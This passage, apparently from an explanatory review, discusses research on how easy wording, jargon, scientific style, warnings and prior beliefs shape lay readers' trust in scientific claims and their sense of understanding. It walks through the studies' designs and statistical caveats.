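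This shows that the feeling cannot guarantee that an explanation is good. It doesn't show that the feeling is useless, since dark clouds are a useful sign of rain although it sometimes rains without them and they sometimes pass over. How useful ease is as a sign of truth depends on how often true and false claims are easy to read:

odds that an easy claim is true = odds that any claim is true × (share of true claims that are easy ÷ share of false claims that are easy)

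The table gives three invented cases. In each of them, half of all the claims a reader meets are true.

| True claims that are easy | False claims that are easy | Chance that an easy claim is true | Chance that a difficult claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

In the top row, readers who put more trust in easy claims do better than readers who ignore ease. This may often be true in life too. People who know a town will give the same correct directions to the station without consulting each other, while people who are wrong tend to make different mistakes. The directions someone has heard most often are therefore probably right. In such cases, familiarity and the ease that comes with it are informative about whether a claim is true.

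In the middle row, a competent science writer or a chatbot can make most claims easy to read, so readers can't use ease to judge whether a claim is true. For example, the explanation of why we should send nuclear waste into the sun is as easy to read as a correct one.

The bottom row is worse, because there trusting easy claims misleads the reader. This could happen with health advice. Someone who invents a remedy can choose a mechanism for its simplicity, whereas someone who describes a real drug has to explain what the body actually does, including the exceptions. Nobody seems to know how common each situation is, though it surely differs between an encyclopedia and a page that sells supplements.

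People can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this, using repeated statements for some and high color contrast for others. Participants found it harder to reverse their usual interpretation when the ease came from repetition. One possible reason is that repetition has been a fairly good guide to truth in their experience, while color contrast has not. If so, feedback on which easy texts turned out to be wrong might teach people to distrust such texts. But readers rarely get this feedback on scientific claims. Someone who believes a false claim about chillies and blood pressure, for example, may never learn that it is false.

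Ease can also be a sign of how much the reader knows, depending on why the text is easy. A biochemist reads the technical statin explanation without effort because she already knows what LDL receptors are, so her ease is good evidence of her knowledge. A layperson reads the everyday version without effort because the writer replaced the terms she would have stumbled over. When several people read the same text, those who find it easier probably know more about the subject, but one person reading several texts may find some easier just because they are better written. The easiness experiments make the second kind of comparison, so the ease they measure is very weak evidence of whether the reader could assess a trial.

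### Four warnings

A video about the easiness effect did not noticeably weaken it. Scharrer's group has instead tried warning readers that a claim is controversial, that its topic is complex, that its source is not credible or that fact-checkers dispute it. Such a warning can make readers more cautious about every text, or it can remove the extra confidence they have in easy ones.

| | Easy text | Difficult text | Gap |
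|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Warning that lowers all confidence | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Warning that removes the easiness effect | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both warnings lower confidence in the easy text by one point, so researchers who tested only easy texts could not tell the warnings apart. But only the warning in the last row corrects what readers wrongly inferred from the easy wording.

*You'd Better Ask an Expert* (2014), a study of complexity warnings, comes closest to testing whether readers misjudge a topic's complexity. Undergraduates read health texts that were easier or harder to understand. The researchers described the knowledge about the topic as complex, described it as simple, or said nothing about its complexity. The students then reported whether they agreed with the claim and would rely on their own decision. An easy text increased their reliance on their own decision less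 when they considered the topic complex. This would be expected if readers of easy texts assume that a topic is simple. Readers of difficult texts already suspect that it is complicated, so they learn less from a warning.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the researchers' definition of complexity included how much there is to know, how intricately the concepts are related, and whether experts hold several different views. A student who relied less on her own decision may have been reacting to disagreement among experts rather than to the difficulty of the subject. Second, the result depends on how complex students considered the topic, which may not match the description they got. Students who see complexity everywhere may be more careful in general.

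The complexity warning also did not remove the whole effect, according to a 2021 summary by Scharrer and colleagues. Fluency could explain the remaining effect, since the easy texts were still easy to read. Alternatively, some students may just not have believed the warning or may have forgotten it by the time they answered.

It is less clear what happens when readers learn that a claim is controversial. In *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (2013), Bromme, Britt and colleagues varied how comprehensible and how controversial information was, and studied the decisions of well-educated laypeople. According to a publisher's annotation, controversy did not reduce how much comprehensible texts made people rely on themselves. Yet members of the same group wrote in 2021 that awareness of controversy can reduce the easiness effect. In Salzmann and colleagues' summary, controversy reduced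 the effect on agreement and on trust in one's own decision, but not on credibility or the wish to consult an expert.

These accounts contradict each other about self-reliance. They could be reconciled if controversy lowered people's trust in their own decisions after both easy and difficult texts, as in the middle row of the table, and the later summaries described this as a weaker easiness effect. Until that is settled, the 2013 study is poor evidence for either explanation. If controversy does weaken the easiness effect, that would give some support to the misjudged complexity explanation, because a dispute among experts suggests that a question is not simple.

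The experiments on source credibility are clearer. Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme (2019), in *Judging scientific information*, gave 48 undergraduates internet texts on health topics that varied in comprehensibility and in the credibility of their supposed authors. Students rightly agreed more strongly and confidently with claims from credible authors, but they did the same with claims from easier texts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 53 other undergraduates and a starker contrast in the authors' credibility, credibility made more difference, but students still favored the easier texts.

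In their 2021 paper, Scharrer and colleagues found it alarming that a source can make up for a lack of credibility by writing clearly. The worry is fair, but the result does little to explain why easy texts have an advantage. Learning that an author is untrustworthy does not make a text harder to read or its topic more complicated, so both explanations predict that the advantage will persist. The result also shows that "confidence" in these experiments doesn't depend only on what readers think of their own abilities. A student can reasonably be more confident that a claim is true because a competent doctor wrote it.

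In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler (2022) had 41 people without medical training read short texts, some easy and some difficult, that made invented health claims. Some texts carried a label saying that independent fact-checkers disputed the information. Readers agreed less with labelled texts, found them less credible and were more inclined to consult an expert, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones.

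A label of this kind gives readers someone else's verdict, which can be useful if the verdict is right. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on labels to decide which news to trust even when the labels were misplaced. So labels can protect people from a false claim without making them better at recognizing when they know too little to judge a claim themselves. A reader who relies on labels has no protection from a false claim that is easy to understand and that nobody has checked.

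Small experiments like these also can't reliably show whether a warning partly works. Suppose a label halves the gap between easy and difficult texts. The average of the gaps with and without the label is then three-quarters of the original gap, while the change is only half of it. If researchers measure the two gaps independently and equally precisely, the standard error (the typical size of chance errors) is also twice as large for the change as for the average. To detect the change as reliably as the average, they would need nine times as many readers, or about 370 instead of 41. So the experiment with labels can't rule out that the labels weakened the easiness effect considerably.

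None of these four warnings told readers that a text was easy because somebody had simplified it. Such a warning would be a natural test of fluency, because readers who know the ease comes from the writer have a reason not to treat it as a sign of truth or of their own knowledge. The failed video came closest, but it explained the effect in general, before the students had seen any of the summaries.

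Having people test their understanding may work better than warning them about it. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, in which jargon made explanations less comprehensible but more satisfying. If satisfaction depended only on ease, jargon should have reduced it. When people tried to produce their own explanations, they overrated poor explanations with jargon less and more accurately judged their own ability to explain.

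The same exercise might help readers of easy texts find gaps in their understanding, but it would do less to reduce their confidence in their own judgment. A reader can explain in her own words how statins lower cholesterol and still be unable to tell whether the trials were any good.

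## Felt understanding compared with tested understanding

Salzmann and colleagues animated texts from an experiment that, unlike most work on the easiness effect, also tested what readers had understood. *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* (Kerwer, Chasiotis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiment, in which 166 laypeople each read both plain language summaries and scientific abstracts of psychological studies. The team's plan, published in advance as *Plain language summaries for psychological studies* (Kerwer, Chasiotis and Rosman, 2020), describes a knowledge test of 24 items, some correct and the rest distractors.

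The plain summaries raised credibility and confidence, and participants also understood the information in them more accurately. So the easiness effect appeared when people also learned more from the easy texts than from the difficult ones, and some of their added confidence may have been deserved.

The test can't show how much of readers' confidence in judging the studies was justified, because it covered only what the summaries reported. It is more comparable to the ratings of comprehensibility. Readers rated the plain summaries easier to follow, and they also understood them better.

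Confidence can rise more than knowledge even when the two gains are equal in standard deviations. Suppose an easy text raises both by 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for test scores and 25 for readers' expected scores, knowledge has risen by 4 points and confidence by 10, so the text has inflated confidence by 6 points.

Researchers need a common scale only when confidence and accuracy both rise. If an easy text raises confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it, confidence has risen too far whatever the scales, though nobody can say by how much. (This assumes a test good enough to have picked up a gain in accuracy.)

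Salzmann and colleagues report that, in an exploratory analysis, Kerwer and colleagues found readers were more interested in getting the full article after a plain summary than after an abstract. The easiness effect would not predict this, and the same readers felt more able to decide without an expert. These answers are compatible, because someone can be curious about an article she doesn't think she needs. But exploratory results are more likely to be flukes, since researchers can look at many outcomes they made no prediction about. The animated versions later produced only a small, nonsignificant difference in the same direction.

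The readers in the 2021 experiment were also unusually well educated, as members of the team later acknowledged. Kerwer et al. therefore ran an online study with 2,451 people from the general population. Each person read two summaries of psychological meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on the same question. People preferred the plain summaries to the scientific abstracts and learned more from them, so the gain in knowledge is not limited to students or to summaries of single studies.

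### A bigger rise in feeling than in scores

A survey by Bredbenner and Simon (2019), in *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, had less flattering results. They chose two papers on HIV. One describes a method for capturing latent cells, in which the virus lies dormant, from patients' blood. The other shows that the virus has lost a pair of letters from its genetic code and so avoids ZAP, a human protein that recognizes the pair.

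For each paper, the researchers wrote a plain language summary of a little over 420 words, recorded it as the narration for an animated video, and drew a graphical abstract, a single image showing the main finding. By a standard readability formula, the published abstracts required about 16 years of schooling and the plain language summaries about ten. The researchers randomly assigned 538 people to see published abstracts, plain language summaries, videos, or graphical abstracts. Participants took a six-question quiz on each paper they saw and rated how much more they understood the research after seeing the summary, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much").

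People who got a plain summary or a video reported more understanding than people who got an abstract or an image, whether or not they worked in science. Their quiz scores differed much less. Bredbenner and Simon call the score differences generally small, though the statistically significant ones favored videos and plain summaries.

The easy formats seem to have mostly improved people's sense of understanding, but the quiz was not very sensitive. One question asked which virus the research was about, and the other five were true or false. Someone who noticed the word "HIV" and guessed the rest would score 3.5 out of 6 on average, which leaves little room for better understanding to raise the score. For example, people in science-related jobs had a median score of 4 on the latent-cell paper after the video and 5 after the plain summary.

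Bredbenner and Simon infer from the similar quiz scores that people can get the main points from any of the formats, but many participants probably knew some of the answers beforehand, since 201 of them worked in science and another 156 in science-related jobs. Everyone saw a summary before taking the quiz, so the scores don't show how much participants learned from it.

The question about understanding has a related problem because it asks how much *more* people understand. A virologist who already knew all about ZAP could truthfully answer "not at all" and then get full marks. The plain summaries also added real-world context for each finding, so they differed from the abstracts in more than wording.

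Salzmann and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that videos and plain summaries are significantly better at improving comprehension. The differences are too small to support such a strong claim. But the survey is also too crude to show that easy formats improve only the feeling of understanding, especially as scores on the 24-item test in the 2021 experiment did show a gain in knowledge.

The survey is more informative about people's preferences. Before seeing a summary, participants rated how much they liked to get scientific news through videos, graphics, research papers and other formats. On the latent-cell paper, those who were given a format they liked did no better on the quiz. On the ZAP paper, people who liked reading research papers scored higher after reading the abstract, with a correlation of 0.29, but they may have known more molecular biology. Bredbenner and Simon could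 not run this check for plain summaries, because almost everyone liked written summaries.

### What a reader can infer from feeling that she understood

Among people given the same format, those who felt they understood the latent-cell paper better had only a weak tendency to score higher on the quiz. The correlation between felt understanding and quiz score was 0.22 among people who watched the video and 0.19 among those who read the plain summary.

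A correlation of 1 would mean that felt understanding predicted scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not help predict them. The table shows what some values in between mean, assuming that both measures are roughly bell-shaped. The middle column gives the chance that, of two readers picked at random, the one who felt she understood more also scored higher. The last column gives the typical spread of scores among readers who felt they understood equally well, as a share of the spread among all readers.

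| Correlation | The more confident reader scored higher | Remaining spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 98% |
| 0.33 | 61% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 44% |

At a correlation of 0.2, a reader whose felt understanding is one standard deviation above average should expect to score only 0.2 standard deviations above average. Her feeling predicts her score only slightly better than assuming she scored the average. A teacher who asked students to raise their hands if they understood would learn almost nothing about whether any particular student did.

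Some of this weakness comes from the quiz. Scores based largely on five true-or-false questions depend a lot on luck, which people's sense of understanding can't predict. Suppose that 40% of the variation in quiz scores reflects real differences in understanding, and that 70% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in how well people feel they understood. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.38 between actual and felt understanding (0.2 divided by the square root of 0.4 × 0.7), which is still too weak to rely on.

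The correlations were stronger for the ZAP paper and significant for all four formats (each p < 0.00018), which in groups of this size requires a correlation of at least about 0.33. Bredbenner and Simon suspect that this paper takes more background knowledge to understand. If so, the higher correlations may mostly reflect the difference between people who know molecular biology and people who don't. A biologist can know that she understands a text about DNA better than a lawyer would and still be bad at telling which parts she has misread.

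Among readers of the latent-cell paper's published abstract, felt and tested understanding were not significantly correlated. Even if that correlation was exactly zero, it would differ from the plain version's by only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 135 and 153 people. The difference is therefore weak evidence that plain wording makes people's sense of understanding more accurate.

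These correlations also cannot show whether readers are overconfident. If a new format made every reader expect 20 points more than before without changing anyone's score, the correlation would stay the same. Bredbenner and Simon nonetheless take the positive correlations to suggest that people felt confident in their answers after the plain summary and the video.

These figures compare different readers, but someone deciding what to reread has to compare her own understanding of different texts. Readers get only about 63% of those comparisons right, as mentioned earlier. So a student who has time to reread one of two chapters, and picks the one she feels less sure of, will pick the wrong one more than a third of the time. Following that feeling is still better than guessing, but a few practice questions would probably be a better guide.

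### Rating, explaining and rating again

People can overestimate their understanding without having read anything. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on this effect, which they named the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work.

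Next, participants wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each of four items worked. They tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale. Their ratings were lower after they wrote the explanations than before.

Most people know, for example, that pulling a zipper's slider up joins the two rows of teeth and pulling it down separates them. They have used zippers thousands of times and can picture the parts, but they may never have asked themselves how the slider forces the teeth together, or why the teeth stay together when someone pulls the fabric sideways. They discover this gap in their understanding when they have to write a step-by-step explanation and don't know the next step.

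Rozenblit and Keil found less overestimation for facts such as national capitals, stories such as movie plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about these kinds of knowledge than about explanations. One likely reason is that they are easier to check. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru can try to recall it and see whether a name comes to mind. An explanation of a mechanism has no obvious end point, so a partial account can seem complete.

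People may also confuse a mechanism with something they understand better. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. She wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the music. Similarly, when people are asked how well they understand a speaker, they may rate their ability to use it rather than their knowledge of its mechanism. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake about natural phenomena, in which people who understand what can be observed assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

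This gives us some reason to be careful about extending the results on plain summaries to all easy explanations. Most of those summaries reported findings, such as what made people volunteer to help refugees, and readers are fairly good at judging whether they know a fact. The everyday version of the statin explanation describes a mechanism. Readers may already think they understand how cholesterol gets into artery walls, and the text could add to a confidence that was already too high, or correct it by giving them some of the steps they were missing. We can't tell which from Rozenblit and Keil's results, because their participants rated their understanding of things they already knew about, without first being given an easy or difficult text.

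The drop in ratings is also only an indirect measure of overconfidence, because the second rating is still people's own judgment of their understanding. The drop shows that they no longer stand by their first rating, but the second could be accurate, still too high, or too low. For example, someone who writes a decent explanation of how a can opener works and then reads an engineer's may underrate her own understanding.

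Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding for an unrelated one. If people become less sure how a toilet flushes after trying to explain a zipper, they can't have found a gap in their explanation of the toilet, because they haven't tried to give one. They may reasonably have concluded that they tend to overrate their understanding. Their drop in confidence about the zipper may also partly reflect this general loss of confidence, along with any gaps they found in their explanation of it.

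A reader of an easy text can find the particular step she is missing by writing out the explanation and comparing it with the text. If she only notices that writing it was hard, she will know that something is wrong but not what to reread.

### Which changes teach readers something

A plain summary differs from an abstract in vocabulary, length, the amount of statistics and often the background it supplies. To find out which of these differences matter, researchers have to compare different versions of plain summaries. Kerwer's group reviewed 33 empirical articles on plain summaries, and only eight included such a comparison.

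*How to Put It Plainly?* (2021), by Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,288 and 2,211 people, chosen to vary in age, gender and education. The researchers measured what they call user experience: how accessible readers found the text, how well they felt they had understood it and how useful they thought it would be for making decisions. They also tested what readers had learned.

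In the first experiment, the researchers varied how the summaries handled technical terms. They left a term unexplained, defined it in a glossary, or replaced it with an everyday phrase, such as "feeling safe in relationships" for "secure attachment". Psychology's technical terms need explaining or replacing more than one might think, because many of them look like ordinary words. A layperson will notice if she doesn't know the word "hepatocytes", but she is much less likely to notice that "attachment" has a special meaning, so a text can feel easy to read because she has misunderstood it.

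Kerwer and colleagues concluded that writers should explain or replace such terms. They also found that too much detail about statistical concepts worsened the user experience. Yet participants in the first experiment had repeatedly asked for more of this detail, including the definition, calculation and interpretation of effect sizes, which measure how large a difference or relationship is. Readers can thus ask for information that lowers their own ratings.

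The study of 2,451 people more clearly separates how readers felt from what they learned. Readers had a worse experience with plain summaries that reported more effects, but they learned no less from them.

Cutting results from a summary might leave readers worse informed without lowering their test scores. For example, a plain summary of the statin trials might give the effects on heart attacks, strokes, muscle pain and diabetes. If the writer dropped muscle pain and diabetes, readers would probably like the summary better and might score just as well on questions about heart attacks, but they wouldn't learn about the side effects. A test would detect this gap only if it included questions about the omitted results.

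Other changes improved readers' knowledge without significantly improving their ratings of the text. In the study of 2,451 people, some summaries contained a statement about publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish striking results more often than unremarkable ones. The researchers expected the statement to affect readers' ratings but found no significant effect. The summaries did teach people what publication bias is, which is the kind of knowledge laypeople need to judge a scientific claim.

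Similarly, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge*, found that a new version of their guideline for writing plain summaries left user experience about the same but helped readers learn more about community-augmented meta-analyses, which researchers keep online and update with new studies. Asking readers only how they liked the summaries would not have revealed this improvement.

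Smoother delivery, by contrast, seems to raise confidence without improving learning. In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, students who watched the fluent lecturer felt surer of what they had learned but had learned no more, so their added confidence was unearned, whatever scale the researchers used. In the word-learning experiments that Undorf describes, people remembered the smoother recordings less well. The smoother versions had the same content as the others, so listeners had nothing extra to learn from them.

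Uninformative photos made people feel that they knew more, while the relevant illustrations of lightning mentioned earlier also raised test scores. Unlike a dramatic photograph of a storm, a diagram that shows where the charge builds up gives readers information they can use to answer questions.

The same reasoning applies to words. Replacing "hepatocytes" with "the liver" lets a layperson connect the sentence to an organ she has heard of and perhaps work out why doctors check liver function in some patients who take statins. Hearing a lecturer read the technical version fluently still wouldn't tell her what a hepatocyte is.

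## When complex or scientific-sounding explanations convince more

An explanation of statins that mentions hepatocytes may impress people more, even if they don't know what a hepatocyte is. Psychologists have also found that laypeople find a text more credible when it has a scientific style, such as references and details of method, which they call the scientificness effect. Editors who simplify a text often cut these details along with the hard words, so although readers may trust the text more because it is easier to read, they may also trust it less because it no longer looks scientific.

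### References, methods and tone

Jonas and Rosman (2023), in *Is the Influence of Author and Text Scientificness on Trustworthiness Mediated by...*, separate the style of a text from the credentials of its author. A text can have references, precise descriptions of method and a neutral tone. An author can have research experience, a suitable affiliation or a commitment to quality standards. They cite earlier work by Thomm and Bromme (2012), among others, in which lay readers found a text more credible if it followed scientific conventions and were more likely to agree with its claims. (This is the same Bromme who helped discover the easiness effect.)

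A text can be both easy to read and scientific in style. The everyday version of the statin explanation could name the journals that published the trials and give the number of patients, without using any hard words. Somebody could also write about hepatocytes in a chatty post with no references.

Jonas and colleagues had 1,467 people each read four short research summaries, and separately varied how easy the summaries were and how scientific their style was. *Easiness versus scientificness* describes the readers as a general population sample. The scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Ease had no detectable effect on how trustworthy either seemed, and it didn't change the effect of style.

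The null result for ease is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat each reader's ratings of easy and difficult texts as a pair, the typical chance error in the average gap is about 0.03 standard deviations with 1,467 readers, compared with 0.15 for the 43 students in the climate experiment. Those students rated authors about 0.8 standard deviations more credible when the text was easy, at least for claims they already agreed with. An effect a quarter of that size would have been obvious in the larger study.

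The experiments differ in other ways that might explain the disagreement.

| Experiment | Readers | What they compared | Effect of the easier material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharrer and colleagues, on climate change | 43 students who believed that humans cause it | Texts full of technical terms, and the same texts in familiar words | More agreement, credibility and confidence, for claims that fitted their beliefs |
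| The 2017 study with press articles | 73 adults of varied education | Articles from outlets for experts and from the popular press | More agreement and confidence |
| Salzmann and colleagues, on animated videos | 179 students | Scientific abstracts and plain language summaries | More credibility, slightly more confidence |
| Jonas and colleagues | 1,467 laypeople | Easier and harder versions of lay-friendly summaries | None on trustworthiness |

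Like the texts that Fick and colleagues used, the harder summaries may have been readable enough that the easier versions made no difference. The results from Jonas and colleagues also concern a different outcome, trust in the text and its author, so they can't show whether the easier versions made readers surer of their own judgment.

 

The effects of easy wording and scientific style may also offset each other when researchers compare real articles. Suppose familiar words add 0.5 points of trust and references add 0.7. If a tabloid article has only the familiar words and an expert digest has only the references, their trust scores will differ by just 0.2 points, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither property matters. This might be why participants in the study that used press articles found both kinds credible.

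A scientific style impressed readers more if they valued checking several sources, had a greater need for a definite answer, or were less inclined to think that personal opinion can justify a scientific claim. Wanting to check several sources is good, but a list of references only helps readers who look some of them up.

### False claims that cite scientists

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, report a similar problem with trust in science. Their four experiments included 1,991 people in the United States. In the first, participants read an article about an invented "Valza Virus" that a government laboratory had supposedly created and covered up. One version cited scientists at prominent universities and described their laboratory studies, while the other quoted activists. Participants rated how convincing the article was and voted on whether a teacher should email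 it to a class on current events. About three-quarters voted to send it.

The experiments also tested a false claim that genetically modified food causes tumors. Across the experiments, people who trusted science were more likely to believe and spread the claims when these came with scientific references. This doesn't establish that trust in science caused the difference, because the researchers measured trust and did not assign it. In the first experiment, they measured it after participants had read the article, whose story about scientists exposing a cover-up could have affected how they answered questions about scientists.

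The two versions differed in evidence as well as style. Both imitated informal websites, but only one claimed that laboratory studies had proved the point. A reader who has never heard of a virus has good reason to take laboratory studies more seriously than an activist's opinion. Her mistake was to assume that the studies existed and supported the article's claim, which she could have checked without knowing any virology.

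In the fourth experiment, reminding people of the value of critical evaluation reduced belief in the false claims, while reminding them of the value of trusting science did not. But the experiment included no true claims, so the critical evaluation reminder may only have made people more doubtful in general.

### Jargon helps explanations that explain nothing

References can make a text look scientific without making it harder to understand, but jargon has both effects. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* describes when each effect is stronger. The researchers began with circular explanations, which only restate what they should explain. One was about candy that gives off sparks when crushed: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." The version with added jargon mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". A third version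 replaced the plain words with jargon, so it was no longer than the original.

Other participants read minimal explanations, which gave slightly more information, or complete ones, which included every step. According to the complete explanation of the candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and the energy discharged can be absorbed and given off again as visible light. The table shows approximate average ratings calculated from the researchers' statistical models. About 730 people took part in each of the three experiments.

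| Explanation | Rating | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Satisfying | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Circular | Comprehensible | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.77 |
| Minimal | Satisfying | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Minimal | Comprehensible | 4.82 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Complete | Satisfying | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| Complete | Comprehensible | 5.23 | 4.68 | 4.40 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Even with jargon, people found these explanations less satisfying than others found the minimal ones in plain words. A writer with something to explain therefore gains nothing by adding jargon, and loses a little by using it in place of ordinary words.

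This fits the easiness experiments better than it first appears to. Scharrer's group gave readers arguments with actual content and replaced technical terms with familiar ones. In the bottom two rows of the table, the similar change from the last column to the "no jargon" column raises both satisfaction and comprehensibility.

It also fits earlier research, summarized in the paper, in which laypeople found explanations, especially poor ones, more satisfying when they contained jargon from neuroscience, mathematics or other sciences. Extra length did not fully account for this. An invented example is "People put off unpleasant tasks because circuits in the prefrontal cortex predispose them to delay." Without the mention of brain circuits, most readers would notice that the explanation is circular, since it amounts to people delaying because they tend to delay.

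The researchers think that laypeople can see the gap in a circular explanation but assume that unfamiliar technical terms fill it. In an experiment with 1,014 people, jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted statistically for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction. The researchers also considered whether jargon works by making the writer seem more expert. This may be part of the reason, since jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. But it can't be the only reason, because jargon also raised perceived expertise for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

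Jargon can make circular explanations more satisfying even when readers don't know the words. The researchers still found this effect when they repeated the experiment with made-up terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", including when the explanations appeared as social media posts. The gains were smaller, at about 0.4 and 0.3 points compared with more than 0.8 for real terms. This may be because real terms carry some meaning even for laypeople, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

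In the three experiments in the table, jargon also made people more inclined to defer to experts, so readers who find an explanation satisfying do not necessarily trust their own judgment more. A reader can think that "charged leptons" probably explain the sparks and still think she would need a physicist to tell her whether they do. This increase in deference is what one would expect from the easiness experiments, even though jargon can make an explanation more satisfying.

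Jargon can still make people overestimate how well they could explain something themselves. In one experiment, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon and predicted how highly someone else would rate their own explanation. They then wrote the explanation, and 421 other people later rated a selection of these. Most writers who had read jargon did not use any. Reading it had raised their expected ratings by 0.79 points, but the ratings their explanations received were only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. By the earlier formula, jargon had inflated their confidence by about 0.65 points. After they had written their explanations, the rise in their expectations shrank to 0.16 points, close to the rise in the ratings they received.

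This comparison was exploratory and covers only 374 people who wrote fairly good explanations. The researchers had predicted that jargon would make people overrate their explanations, but on the whole participants underrated them, so this seems to be inflation without general overconfidence.

Writing an explanation also reduced jargon's boost to satisfaction with circular explanations from about 1.1 points to 0.5, and trying to answer a follow-up question reduced it from about 1.0 to 0.5. People who had just failed to fill the gap themselves still found circular explanations somewhat more satisfying when they contained jargon.

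Jargon may work differently when there is a lot of it, because a reader who accepts one sentence about leptons might give up on a whole page about them. In the experiment by Bullock and colleagues, readers who saw jargon were less willing to believe the science. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, told Ohio State News that defining the terms doesn't help, because readers already feel that the message isn't for them.

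### One cause or several

Simplicity can also mean naming few causes, which none of these experiments varied. The complete explanations were more satisfying than the circular ones, but they added steps between one cause and its effect rather than further causes.

Whether people should prefer fewer causes depends on how common the causes are. Suppose a patient has a rash and a cough. One disease, which affects 1 in 1,000 people, always causes both. Another condition, which affects 1 in 20, causes the rash, and a third, which affects 1 in 25, causes the cough. If these two conditions occur independently, 1 person in 500 has both, so the patient is twice as likely to have the two conditions as the single disease. If each of the two conditions affected 1 in 100, the single disease would be ten times as likely as the pair.

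If readers look for gaps in explanations, those who know least about a subject may find an explanation with one cause most convincing, because they are least able to notice what it omits. Someone who knows only that cholesterol is bad for the heart may be satisfied with an explanation of heart attacks that mentions nothing else, but someone whose thin, athletic uncle smoked and had a heart attack at fifty will wonder why smoking is missing.

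### Claims that readers already accept or reject

Readers' prior beliefs may also determine whether ease matters. In the climate experiment, two of the texts contradicted the students' beliefs by attributing climate change to the sun's activity or the earth's orbit. The table shows the average rating after an easy text minus the average after a difficult one. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two kinds of claim.

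| Rating from 1 to 7 | Claim fitted beliefs | Claim contradicted beliefs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement after reading | +0.84 | +0.21 | 0.066 |
| Credibility of the author | +1.45 | +0.24 | 0.003 |
| Confident of deciding on present knowledge | +1.05 | +0.30 | 0.032 |
| Wants further information in order to decide | −0.61 | −0.03 | 0.053 |
| Wants to find an expert and rely on them | −0.98 | +0.27 | below 0.001 |

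None of the gaps for contradictory claims was significant. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a text that challenges readers' beliefs reminds them how little they know, as a difficult text does, so easy wording no longer reassures them.

There is good evidence that easy wording affected credibility and the wish for an expert only when claims fitted students' beliefs. The evidence is weaker for confidence, because with 43 students the data are compatible with easy wording raising confidence in claims that contradicted their beliefs by up to about 0.8 points. It would be safer to say that easy wording mattered more for claims that fitted their beliefs.

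Even that may be too strong a conclusion for agreement. The students had also rated the claims before reading, and these ratings were slightly uneven by chance. Agreement with fitting claims rose by 0.05 points after an easy text and fell by 0.51 after a difficult one, a difference of 0.56. Agreement with contradictory claims rose by 0.53 after an easy text and by 0.07 after a difficult one, a difference of 0.46. The advantage of easy wording, measured as change in agreement, was therefore about the same for both kinds of claim, and the paper reports no significant difference between them. Easy texts may have made students a little less sure that the sun was not to blame.

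Scharrer and colleagues also describe an experiment with a different result, in which simple language made people more favorable to policies that matched their politics and more hostile to those that didn't. It may just have helped them see which side a policy was on. Every version of the climate texts stated the main claim in plain words, which avoided this problem. Policies also depend partly on values, so people have less reason to defer to experts about them.

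### Predicting which effect will appear

The strongest evidence is that jargon's effect depends on whether the explanation answers the question. Researchers randomly assigned jargon to good and bad explanations and found that it helped only the bad ones, although they tested just a handful of topics. The effect also depends on what readers are asked to rate, since the same jargon can make an explanation seem more satisfying but harder to understand, and can make readers more likely to consult an expert.

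The evidence that readers' prior beliefs matter comes mainly from 43 students who agreed with one another about climate change. Nobody knows whether people who doubt that humans cause it would respond the same way.

Ease may matter only when the difficult version is very difficult, which would explain why large studies with fairly readable texts have found little. References and jargon may work differently because a reader can ignore a reference and still follow the sentence. Both ideas are conjecture, but if they are right, adding a reference to the everyday statin explanation should make people trust it more, and adding the word "hepatocytes" should not. Replacing every plain word with a technical one should make people trust the explanation less and lead more of them to consult a doctor.

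## Awareness of one's limits, and whether the added confidence is a mistake

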